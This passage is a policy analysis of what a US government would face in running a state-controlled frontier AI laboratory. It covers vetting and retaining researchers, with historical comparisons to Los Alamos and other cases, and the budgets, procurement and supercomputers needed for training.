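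Allied nationals are easier to admit. A British or Canadian researcher could qualify for limited access to anything the United States was willing to share with their government. Or the ally could vet its own citizens and lend them to the laboratory, as Britain did in 1943. The United States would then have to trust the ally's vetting, as it did when it admitted Fuchs. The ally would probably expect to use the model, and it might want that access guaranteed in law, because in 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain and British scientists had to work out much of the bomb again for themselves. These arrangements would not help researchers from China or, in most cases, India.

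In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) prefer judging people individually by the risk they pose to excluding whole nationalities. They are writing about American AI laboratories in general, but a government could apply the idea to its own laboratory. The President could amend the 1995 order to create a special authorization for noncitizen AI researchers, with checks on their finances, travel and contacts for as long as they had access. This would need a vote in Congress only if the laboratory was at a site from which Congress has already barred those researchers. Investigators would still struggle to check a person's life in China, so the authorization would work best for researchers who had lived in the United States since they were students.

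## Keeping researchers when the state takes control

Even after recruiting and clearing its researchers, a state laboratory would have to keep them from leaving or doing less work. In past upheavals, far fewer scientists and engineers left than said they might. But those who left were sometimes among the best, and a laboratory with a lead of a few months could not spare many of them.

### Why control might ruin a laboratory

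The fullest version of this argument comes from jhallard, who is probably John Allard, an engineer who uses the same handle on his personal website and mentions a job at OpenAI there.

In the essay's scenario, the government compels Anthropic to retrain its model without some of its refusals. The government can seize code and chips, but not tacit knowledge, and a handful of researchers make the difference between a leading laboratory and a mediocre one. They can leave easily, because many are rich and California does not enforce non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival. Before anyone resigns, people stop working late, write more formally and spend time documenting that they did nothing wrong. The company delivers the retrained model, but takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, and the company has to reorganise their teams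 around colleagues who know the work less well.

Nuclear weapons provide good evidence that tacit knowledge matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated how hard the work would be. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had not expected.

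The United States later lost some of this knowledge. When it set out to refurbish a submarine warhead in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in the warhead. GAO reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The problem cost about $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year. Engineers eventually discovered that their cleaner modern process removed an impurity the material needed, something the original workers had never known.

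A government that took over an AI laboratory would be in a much better position, because it would start with the code, the records of past experiments and, at first, most of the staff. AI knowledge also seems to spread quickly. Chinese laboratories were only months behind in early 2026, and xAI got close to the leaders within about two years of its founding by hiring experienced researchers and building a huge computing cluster. Losing the staff's tacit knowledge would therefore probably set the laboratory back by months rather than years, though that is still enough to lose the American lead.

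Individual researchers look easier to replace than the essay suggests, at least for a company that can keep hiring. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 and took several senior colleagues with him, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT two years later. In 2024 it lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and another co-founder, and it stayed at the frontier. The more lasting harm from the first departures was that the people who left founded a competitor, Anthropic. A state laboratory might likewise survive losing its best people but then have to compete with them.

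A mass departure would be much worse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. The board took Altman back within five days. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. A government would be harder to intimidate than a board, but it would also need the staff to train models.

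There is also some evidence that work slows before people resign. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), the economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched US federal personnel records to voter registrations. Career civil servants did not leave in greater numbers when the party they opposed won the presidency. But when procurement officers worked under a president of the other party, the contracts they supervised ran later and further over budget, with overruns about 8% larger than average. The effect is modest, but procurement officers take the job knowing that presidents change, so AI researchers who had joined a private company might react more strongly.

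### How many people leave

Los Alamos lost most of its staff within months of the end of the war. *Los Alamos: Beginning of an Era*, a history of the laboratory, reports a staff of 3,000 at the wartime peak and about 1,000 in October 1945. In a discussion published in Los Alamos Science (1983), Carson Mark, who later ran the laboratory's theoretical physics, remembered that the staff shrank "by some very large factor, two or perhaps three." Some of the people needed to assemble a bomb had gone. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*, weapons work languished until the summer of 1946, when the United States tested two slightly improved plutonium bombs.

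Universities were offering large salaries, and nobody knew whether the laboratory would survive. Many people also disliked the way the army ran the town, where the water pipes froze for weeks in February 1946. In a policy paper of August 1946, reprinted in *The Postwar Laboratory* (Meade, 2016), six senior staff members also doubted that researchers would stay enthusiastic in peacetime about engineering, logistics and routine production. They wanted to hand most of this work to other organisations. A frontier AI laboratory also has plenty of routine work, and could not easily hand it to others.

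The new director, Norris Bradbury, persuaded some people individually that staying was in the national interest. In May 1946 he announced that the laboratory would stop paying for departing employees' travel home in September. This forced undecided employees to choose, and staff numbers stabilized. The laboratory grew from 1,200 employees that year to 3,000 in 1954, and many senior wartime scientists came back as consultants, often for months at a time.

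These people left Los Alamos because the war was over, so their departure is weak evidence of how researchers react to a government takeover. It is better evidence of how a laboratory recovers from losing staff. Los Alamos had the hydrogen bomb by 1952, but the United States had no nuclear-armed rival during the laboratory's weakest year.

American science in 2025 is a closer test of what people do when they dislike a government's decisions. After the Trump administration cut research grants and dismissed federal scientists, three-quarters of the more than 1,600 people who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving the country. The respondents chose to take part, so the angriest were probably overrepresented. On *Nature*'s jobs board, American scientists submitted 32% more applications for posts abroad in the first three months of 2025 than a year before, though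 this doesn't show how many moved. Aix-Marseille University in France received 298 applications for about 20 posts meant for scientists leaving the United States, so a shortage of places also held people back.

Many more people left the government itself. *Science* magazine counted 10,109 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health who left federal jobs in 2025, about 14% of those employed at the end of 2024. Most retired or resigned, although many were under pressure to go. The figure does not show how many moved abroad, but a state AI laboratory would have the same problem if its researchers left for a domestic company.

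Many Russian programmers moved abroad after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2022, Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 technology workers, roughly a tenth of the industry, had left, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Johannes Wachs, a computational social scientist, independently checked how many had left in *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023) by revisiting the public profiles of active developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of those who had been in Russia in 2021, 11.1% listed a new country by November 2022, compared with 2.8% of developers in similar countries nearby. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, so the true share may be higher. The developers who left were more active and better connected than those who stayed.

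An American takeover would be unlikely to drive so many people abroad, since the Russians were escaping a war and possible conscription. But well-known researchers would probably again be the first to leave, because they can find other jobs more easily than average ones. Losing the best 10% of its researchers would damage a laboratory more than the fall in headcount would suggest.

### What staff did in the Pentagon dispute

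The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 came close to the start of jhallard's scenario, and staff at competing laboratories publicly took Anthropic's side. Within days, more than 300 Google employees and 60 from OpenAI had signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to refuse the same surveillance and weapons uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

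Few others publicly gave the dispute as a reason for leaving. The pattern was similar at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, but only about a dozen resigned.

Still, these episodes may understate how many people would leave after a takeover. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, so many of the employees who felt most strongly got what they wanted without resigning. But the letter's signatories objected to particular uses of AI, not to public ownership. A state laboratory that ruled out those uses might retain most of them, if they believed the next administration would keep the promise.

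### Exit bans and non-compete terms

A government could also try to stop researchers from leaving. In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country. Manus, a start-up, had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta.

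These limits evidently did not cripple Chinese AI, although nobody knows how well the laboratories would have done without them. They also did not stop researchers from changing employers within China. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, went to the electronics company Xiaomi in 2025. Chinese officials also do not seem to rely on compulsion alone. According to the Cairo Review, their policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes.

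In 1934 the Soviet Union imposed an exit ban on Pyotr Kapitsa, one of its best physicists, who was visiting Moscow and ran a laboratory in Cambridge. He did almost no experiments for about two years. The government built him an institute and bought his equipment from Cambridge, and in 1937 he discovered superfluidity, the ability of very cold liquid helium to flow without friction, for which he later won a Nobel Prize. In 1945 he quarrelled with Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the Soviet bomb, and left the project. The ban kept Kapitsa in the country, but he did his best work on a subject he chose himself, and the state could not make him stay on the bomb project.

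Compulsion works better on people who share the goal. Many of the technicians and young scientists at wartime Los Alamos were drafted soldiers whom the army could order to stay. They worked hard during the war, but according to Mark they were "very eager to get back" to their studies when it ended.

Non-compete agreements are a milder restraint. Google DeepMind has reportedly used them in Britain to keep some departing researchers away from rivals for up to a year on full pay. This protects secrets and slows competitors, but the laboratory pays people who no longer work for it. The agreements reduce movement somewhat. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that the state's inventors then became about 8% less likely to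 change employers, relative to inventors in states that did not enforce the agreements.

The effect on effort is less certain. In *Driving Performance* (2013), On Amir and Orly Lobel paid 1,028 people to do short online tasks and told some of them that they could not accept the same type of task later. On a tedious search for numbers that added up to ten, 61% of the restricted group gave up, compared with 41% of the others. There was no such drop in effort on a word-association task. A few minutes of online work is a poor model of a research career, but the result suggests that a restriction may do most harm to the dull, careful work that a training run needs.

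Officials would also find it hard to tell when researchers were deliberately doing less than they could. They can check whether someone came to work, but not whether that person bothered to investigate an odd result. A failed experiment doesn't prove a lack of effort either, because the idea may have been bad.

### If researchers had nowhere else to go

If the state controlled every large AI computer in the country, researchers who wanted to train frontier models would have to work for the state or emigrate. This is probably the best reply to jhallard. The most sought-after researchers might still find work in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, or in the Gulf states, but most others would have fewer options.

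But a monopoly would not hold people who were content to do something else. In late 1945 no other laboratory could build an atomic bomb, yet most of the Los Alamos staff left to teach, study or work in industry. AI researchers with several million dollars each could retire. Secrecy would give researchers a reason to stay but also a reason not to join, because someone who had spent three years on classified training methods could not publish them or use them in another job.

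Some staff might prefer public control. OpenAI attracted excellent researchers when it was a nonprofit that offered them little prospect of getting rich. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Keeping staff would be easiest then, because their shares would be worth little and other AI companies would probably be cutting jobs too. But Schneier justifies the proposal by the public interest and provides no evidence of what employees want. No one appears to have surveyed them on whether they would work for a nationalized laboratory.

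Lockwood (2024), a supercomputing engineer who has worked for both a national laboratory and Microsoft, is more sceptical. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI and thinks its supporters wrongly treat hiring and retention as a matter of "cutting a bigger check". If Lockwood is right, a state laboratory would have to improve daily working life as well as close the pay gap.

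### AI agents as substitutes for staff

Automation could make researchers less necessary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

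AI agents could ease a state laboratory's shortage of engineers, because they are taking over that kind of work. A state that took over a laboratory would get them with the model's parameters, and they cannot resign. However, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is about twice the highest federal pay limit. Congress would probably still object less to a large computing bill than to a large salary.

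METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic by reviewing internal data over 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

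Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. The post uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. The formula can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of researchers leaving. The table assumes that research labour falls in proportion to the number of researchers.

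| Researchers who leave | Loss of pace with the same computing | Extra computing needed to restore the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 14% |
| 25% | 15% | 42% |
| 50% | 32% | 133% |
| Two-thirds, as at Los Alamos | 45% | 283% |

On this model, a laboratory could survive quite large losses of staff, particularly if the state gave it more computers. But the formula treats all researchers as equally good, so it would underestimate the damage if the best left first. Better agents would make up for the losses only if they could do the work of the people who left. If they only made each remaining researcher more productive, a laboratory that had lost half its staff would stay just as far behind, because its rivals would have the same agents.

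So far, AI systems cannot do all of a researcher's work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* described people as still setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Choosing a research direction has no clear answer and depends heavily on the tacit knowledge that jhallard thinks a government cannot seize.

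jhallard accepts that automation may eventually undermine the essay's own argument. Officials have little power over 200 researchers who can walk out, but a company in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. The alternative is that automation stops short of the last 50 or so people, whose judgement nothing can replace. Each of them would then have more bargaining power than before.

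A government that expected the first outcome would do better to delay a takeover. OpenAI is aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a takeover after that might cause far fewer damaging resignations than one now.

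## Buying enough computing

The US government knows how to buy very large computers, but it buys them slowly. Its most powerful ones took between five and ten years to go from the first public step to regular scientific use. OpenAI's computing power is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a state laboratory that ordered as many chips as OpenAI had at the time, and received them two years later, would then have about a sixteenth of OpenAI's computing power.

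### How an agency buys a supercomputer

The Energy Department owns the government's fastest publicly known computers. To buy a new one, it first writes a statement of mission need, which explains what it cannot do with its existing machines. Officials compare the options, estimate a range of costs and ask Congress for money. The laboratory that will house the machine then publishes a request for proposals listing what the computer must do, and vendors bid for the contract.

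The department wanted chips for its exascale computers that did not yet exist, so it paid for development as well as for the machines. In 2017 it promised $258 million for research to six companies, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, on condition that they covered at least 40% of the total cost. The later purchase contracts also included money for engineering that the vendors would not have done for their commercial customers.

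While the vendor builds the machine, the laboratory prepares the site. Livermore spent about $100 million to nearly double its computing centre's power supply, to 85 megawatts, before its exascale machine arrived. The last step is an acceptance test, in which staff run scientific programs on the computer for days or weeks to check its speed, its answers and how often it breaks down. The laboratory holds back much of the price until the machine passes, which gives the vendor a strong reason to fix any faults.

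The budget process also adds delays. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending or promising money that Congress has not yet appropriated, and knowingly breaking it is a crime. An agency can plan a purchase over several years, but it usually has to make later payments conditional on later votes. When Los Alamos announced two new computers in October 2025, for example, it described the money as "contingent upon the availability of appropriations" (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). A supplier that has to order chips a year or more ahead would want a firmer promise or a higher price. Anthropic has signed computing contracts that it cannot cancel. An agency could do the same only if Congress first gave it the money or special authority.

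Congress also sets spending annually, and is often late. The President requested fiscal 2027 money on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, and a House committee approved its version of the energy bill on 22 April. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but by late November Congress had not settled its spending and faced a deadline of 11 December. In such gaps it normally passes a temporary law that continues last year's spending and forbids most new projects. The department had to start drafting this request in 2025, so a computer included in it might get its first money in 2027. Delays matter less once a project has money, because the department can carry most unspent science funds into the next year.

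### Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan

Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, had the worst delays. In April 2015 the department announced that Intel would deliver it in 2018 for $200 million. In 2017 Intel dropped the chip the design depended on. The department then asked for a much faster, exascale machine to be delivered in 2021, and the price rose to about $500 million. Intel had trouble manufacturing the replacement chip too, and did not finish installing the hardware until June 2023. Argonne opened Aurora to researchers in January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025).

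Intel seems to have borne much of the extra cost. In 2021 it warned of a charge of about $300 million in its federal business, which industry analysts linked to Aurora. The government paid two and a half times the original price for a computer more than five times as fast as the one it first ordered, but it waited almost seven extra years. Making the vendor pay for cost overruns does not make up for the time a laboratory loses.

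Frontier, at Oak Ridge, went much better. The department asked for bids in April 2018 and signed a contract in May 2019. Most of the machine arrived on schedule in 2021. In May 2022 it became the first computer to pass the exascale mark on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It still wasn't ready for general use, because with tens of thousands of processors, something failed every few hours. Engineers spent most of a year making it reliable.

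El Capitan, which Livermore uses mainly for nuclear weapons work, came out of the same request for bids. The laboratory accepted some delay by waiting until 2020 to choose the processors, so that it could get better ones. A first rack of El Capitan appeared on the TOP500 in June 2024, according to Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024), and the full machine took first place that November. By June 2026, TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked it second to LineShine, a Chinese computer in Shenzhen.

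The table sets these machines beside Lux, a newer one at Oak Ridge, and Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in Memphis.

| Computer | AI chips or main processors | Announced | First promised for | In regular use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | April 2015 | 2018 | January 2025 | $200 million, later about $500 million |
| Frontier | About 38,000 | May 2019 | 2021 | April 2023 | Over $600 million |
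| El Capitan | 44,544 | August 2019 | Late 2022 | Early 2025 | About $600 million |
| Lux | Over 4,000 | October 2025 | Early 2026 | November 2026 | Not published separately |
| Colossus, first phase | Over 100,000 | June 2024 | Autumn 2025, reportedly | September 2024 | Roughly $4 billion |

xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI calls this astonishing and puts the usual time for a data centre of that size at one to two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. xAI bought chips that Nvidia was already making in large numbers and put them in an empty factory, and the 122 days leave out much of the planning. It also spent several times as much as the department paid for any of its computers. A state laboratory could buy standard chips too, and would probably have to.

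Some of xAI's methods would be harder for an agency to copy. Elon Musk could commit billions of dollars without a competition or a vote. When the local grid could not supply enough power, xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them before it had permits, which led to complaints about pollution and threats to sue. A federal agency normally has to study the environmental effects of a large project before building it. Those reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less now because the current administration wants data centres built quickly.

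### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, the government's largest current AI programme, which President Trump began by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its main pieces are the American Science Cloud, a shared network of the laboratories' computers, data and models, and a consortium that develops AI models for science (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *Genesis Mission*). The programme shows how fast the government can assemble money and machines for AI when the President has made it a priority, though it does not amount to a frontier laboratory.

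In July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put federal commitments at more than $5 billion (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). It is hard to say how much of that is new. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the mission's research funding to the department's ordinary annual budget. The 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Darío Gil, the official in charge, has disputed reports that the mission is taking money from other research.

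In October 2026, 11 companies also pledged AI tools and computing credits with a stated value of $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The pledges probably cost the companies less than that. Scientists can spend the credits only on the donor's own services, so a state laboratory could not use them to buy its own machines.

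The main request for new public money is the administration's proposal to spend $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 on a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, for which Congress provided nothing in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Most of the money would go toward running new AI supercomputers and improving the buildings and power supply around them. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that it would come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects. The House's energy bill included no money for the office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The full request equals what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure about every 25 days in the first half of 2026.

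### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

The Department of Energy has tried to get around slow budgets by sharing computers with their makers, starting with Lux. The companies supply the computers and the capital, the department hosts the computers, and both sides use them, according to an official quoted in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025).

The department announced in October 2025 that Lux would be ready in early 2026. In July it was still under construction, and Oak Ridge expected the first funded projects to start in October, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. Lux entered the TOP500 at number 14 on 16 November, and TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported its opening four days later. It took nearly 13 months from announcement to opening, several years less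 than Frontier, but opened roughly eight months later than promised.

The partnership saved time partly because Lux uses AMD processors that were already on sale. Discovery, which the department announced on the same day and bought through an ordinary competition, will use processors that AMD was still developing. Oak Ridge expects Discovery to be delivered in 2028 and used for science in 2029. An ordinary purchase of chips already on the market might therefore have been nearly as quick as the partnership, once the laboratory had the money.

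Under the published terms for Lux, the government controls the machine but does not get all of its computing time. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates it for the department. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a group of eight AI chips. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, and the rest go to paying users and to AMD for development and testing. The government's half equals about 1,600 chips running all year. By peak speed, all of Lux equals about 10,000 H100s, so the Genesis half is about 0.3% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

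The two machines planned for Argonne are larger. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but in mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". Argonne does not appear to have announced the opening of either since. Equinox will go into Argonne's existing computing building. Solstice, a 200-megawatt second phase according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*, would draw nearly seven times as much power as El Capitan. The announcement gave no date for Solstice.

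It is also unclear how much each partner will pay for Solstice. The department, Nvidia and Oracle have said they will share the investment and the computing power, but they have not published the proportions, and spokespeople for the laboratories declined to give Zhang further details in 2025. The second phase of Colossus, which brought it to about 200,000 chips, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. At the same price per chip, Solstice would cost about $5 billion, more than four times the annual budget of the department's scientific computing programme. If the project is going ahead at full size, the companies must therefore be covering most of the cost.

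The partnership lets the department use donated computers without asking Congress to buy the chips, but the department still needs money from Congress to run them. At $60 a megawatt-hour, 200 megawatts of electricity would cost about $105 million a year, and the department would also need staff and new power lines. The $1.2 billion request was partly meant to cover such costs for Lux, Equinox and Solstice.

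A state laboratory that wanted all 100,000 chips for a training run might also have to wait for Nvidia and Oracle to finish using their share, or pay them to give it up. A government could insist on priority when it signs the contract, but companies would presumably contribute less on those terms.

### A national project on the scale of Apollo

A government could conceivably spend much more. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA's budget was about 0.8% of American GDP. The same share today would be $244 billion a year. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a national project with that budget could carry out a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times larger than the largest run when they wrote, which used about 4×10^26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 3.

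Their calculation starts from the number of operations per second that a dollar buys:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

- The project spends $244 billion in each of three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
- A dollar buys 30% more computing each year, which gives the terms in brackets.
- The starting price of 2.2×10^10 FLOP per second per dollar implies about $45,000 for each H100 and its share of the server.
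- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and its utilization (the share of the machines' peak speed that it achieves) is 40%.
- The final 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed of the chips.

Berg and Ho check the result by projecting Nvidia's sales. If the project gathered most of the AI chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which they calculate could perform 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Using the utilization and number format from the first method gives a result closer to 1.8×10^29, which still supports the headline figure.

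The power estimate is less reliable. Berg and Ho expect 27 million H100 equivalents to need 7.4 gigawatts (New York City uses 5.7 on average) and argue that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But they seem to assume that chips working at 40% of their peak speed use only 40% of their peak power. Chips in a training run draw much closer to full power. Without that assumption, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, roughly twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity they cite.

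The calculation also assumes that every chip is used for a single run for 100 days, while laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a jump of this size would need intermediate test runs, which take time regardless of funding. They do not account for the effect of such large orders on chip prices or a possible war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

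No such project has begun. If one started in January 2027, it would have only the third year's money before the deadline. On the same assumptions, that would pay for a run of about 5×10^28 FLOP, but all the chips would have to arrive in time for the run to start by September. A government buying new machines therefore could not meet the original target for 2027.

If OpenAI's computing power kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, as many as Berg and Ho expected from the whole national project. Growth will probably be slower. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because companies have to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories.

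### Public and private budgets

The large technology companies now spend a far larger share of the economy than Apollo did. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites abroad, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth in spending.

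| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Energy Department's scientific computing programme, fiscal 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Request for the new AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion |
| Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, period not stated | Over $5 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| OpenAI's planned computing, 2026 | $50 billion |
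| Request for the whole Energy Department, fiscal 2027 | $53.9 billion |
| Amazon's capital spending, 2026 | About $220 billion |
| Berg and Ho's national project, each year | $244 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together, 2026 | Up to $740 billion |

To match OpenAI's $50 billion computing bill alone, Congress would have to almost double the Energy Department's budget, about 60% of which is for nuclear weapons and related work. The United States could afford this, since it is less than 0.2% of GDP. But Congress has so far hesitated over $1.2 billion, and it would have to approve a larger sum every year for as long as the private companies kept growing.

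If chip factories had already sold their output for the year, the government could not get enough chips with money alone. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders first, and Berg and Ho note that officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Every chip obtained this way would be one that a company had expected to receive, so a very large purchase would be something like taking over machines that belong to others.

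### Buying machines or taking them over

Taking over existing data centres is much faster than building new ones because they already have power, permits and staff who know how to run them. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest single project, and bring forward growth in the size of training runs by about a year. This gain would come only once. OpenAI's computing grew by about as much in each of the past two years, so the state would soon have to start buying more.

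The machines would also be less useful together than the total suggests. Google's models run mostly on chips Google designed, Amazon has its own chips too, and programs written for one kind need a lot of work to run well on another. The data centres are scattered across the country, so it is harder to use them all for one training run. Many also serve banks, hospitals and other businesses, and the government would have to decide which of these customers to turn away.

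The people who run the machines matter at least as much as the hardware. The Frontier supercomputer took most of a year to become reliable even with its makers on site, so a government that seized a cluster and lost its engineers could be unable to use much of it. The obvious solution is to leave Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle in charge and rent computing from them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A state laboratory could start renting within weeks if the cloud companies had spare chips, or if it took over an existing laboratory along with its rental contracts.

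An agency that rented computing by taking on Anthropic's contracts would not have to buy a new machine, but it would need Congress to fund the contracts every year. A government corporation might do better, because it could pay its suppliers from sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost twice its spending on computing and infrastructure. But the corporation would probably also need to borrow, and Congress limits that too. The Tennessee Valley Authority may have no more than $30 billion of bonds outstanding, a ceiling that Congress last raised in 1979. That amount would cover about seven months of OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026.

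## Training models on government machines

The largest computers at the US national laboratories are fast enough to train a language model comparable to some commercial ones, but one team would need a whole machine for months. Teams there almost never get that, and the language models the laboratories have trained on their own are tiny by industry standards.

### Scientific computers and training clusters

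A scientific computing centre serves many research projects at once. Scientists apply for a number of node-hours, usually once a year, and software schedules their jobs. Most jobs use only part of the machine and have to stop within a day so that others can run. When Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a small language model on Frontier in late 2024, they had to split the run into 21 segments of up to 12 hours. A frontier laboratory gives its main run a cluster for weeks or months, and its other researchers use other machines.

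Lux is more flexible for paying users. The smallest purchase the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility allows is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 of the machine's roughly 500 nodes for 18 days.

Simulation and training also need different levels of numerical precision. In a simulation of the climate or a nuclear weapon, each step builds on the last and rounding errors accumulate, so programs mostly use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Training can use 8-bit numbers, which are accurate to only one or two digits, because each adjustment to the parameters is small and already approximate, since it is based on a random sample of text. Chips work much faster with less precise numbers. Lux has a peak speed of 20 exaFLOP (20 billion billion operations) per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 63 times its 64-bit peak of 0.317. The TOP500 ranks computers by their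 64-bit speed, so a computer's rank is a poor guide to its usefulness for training.

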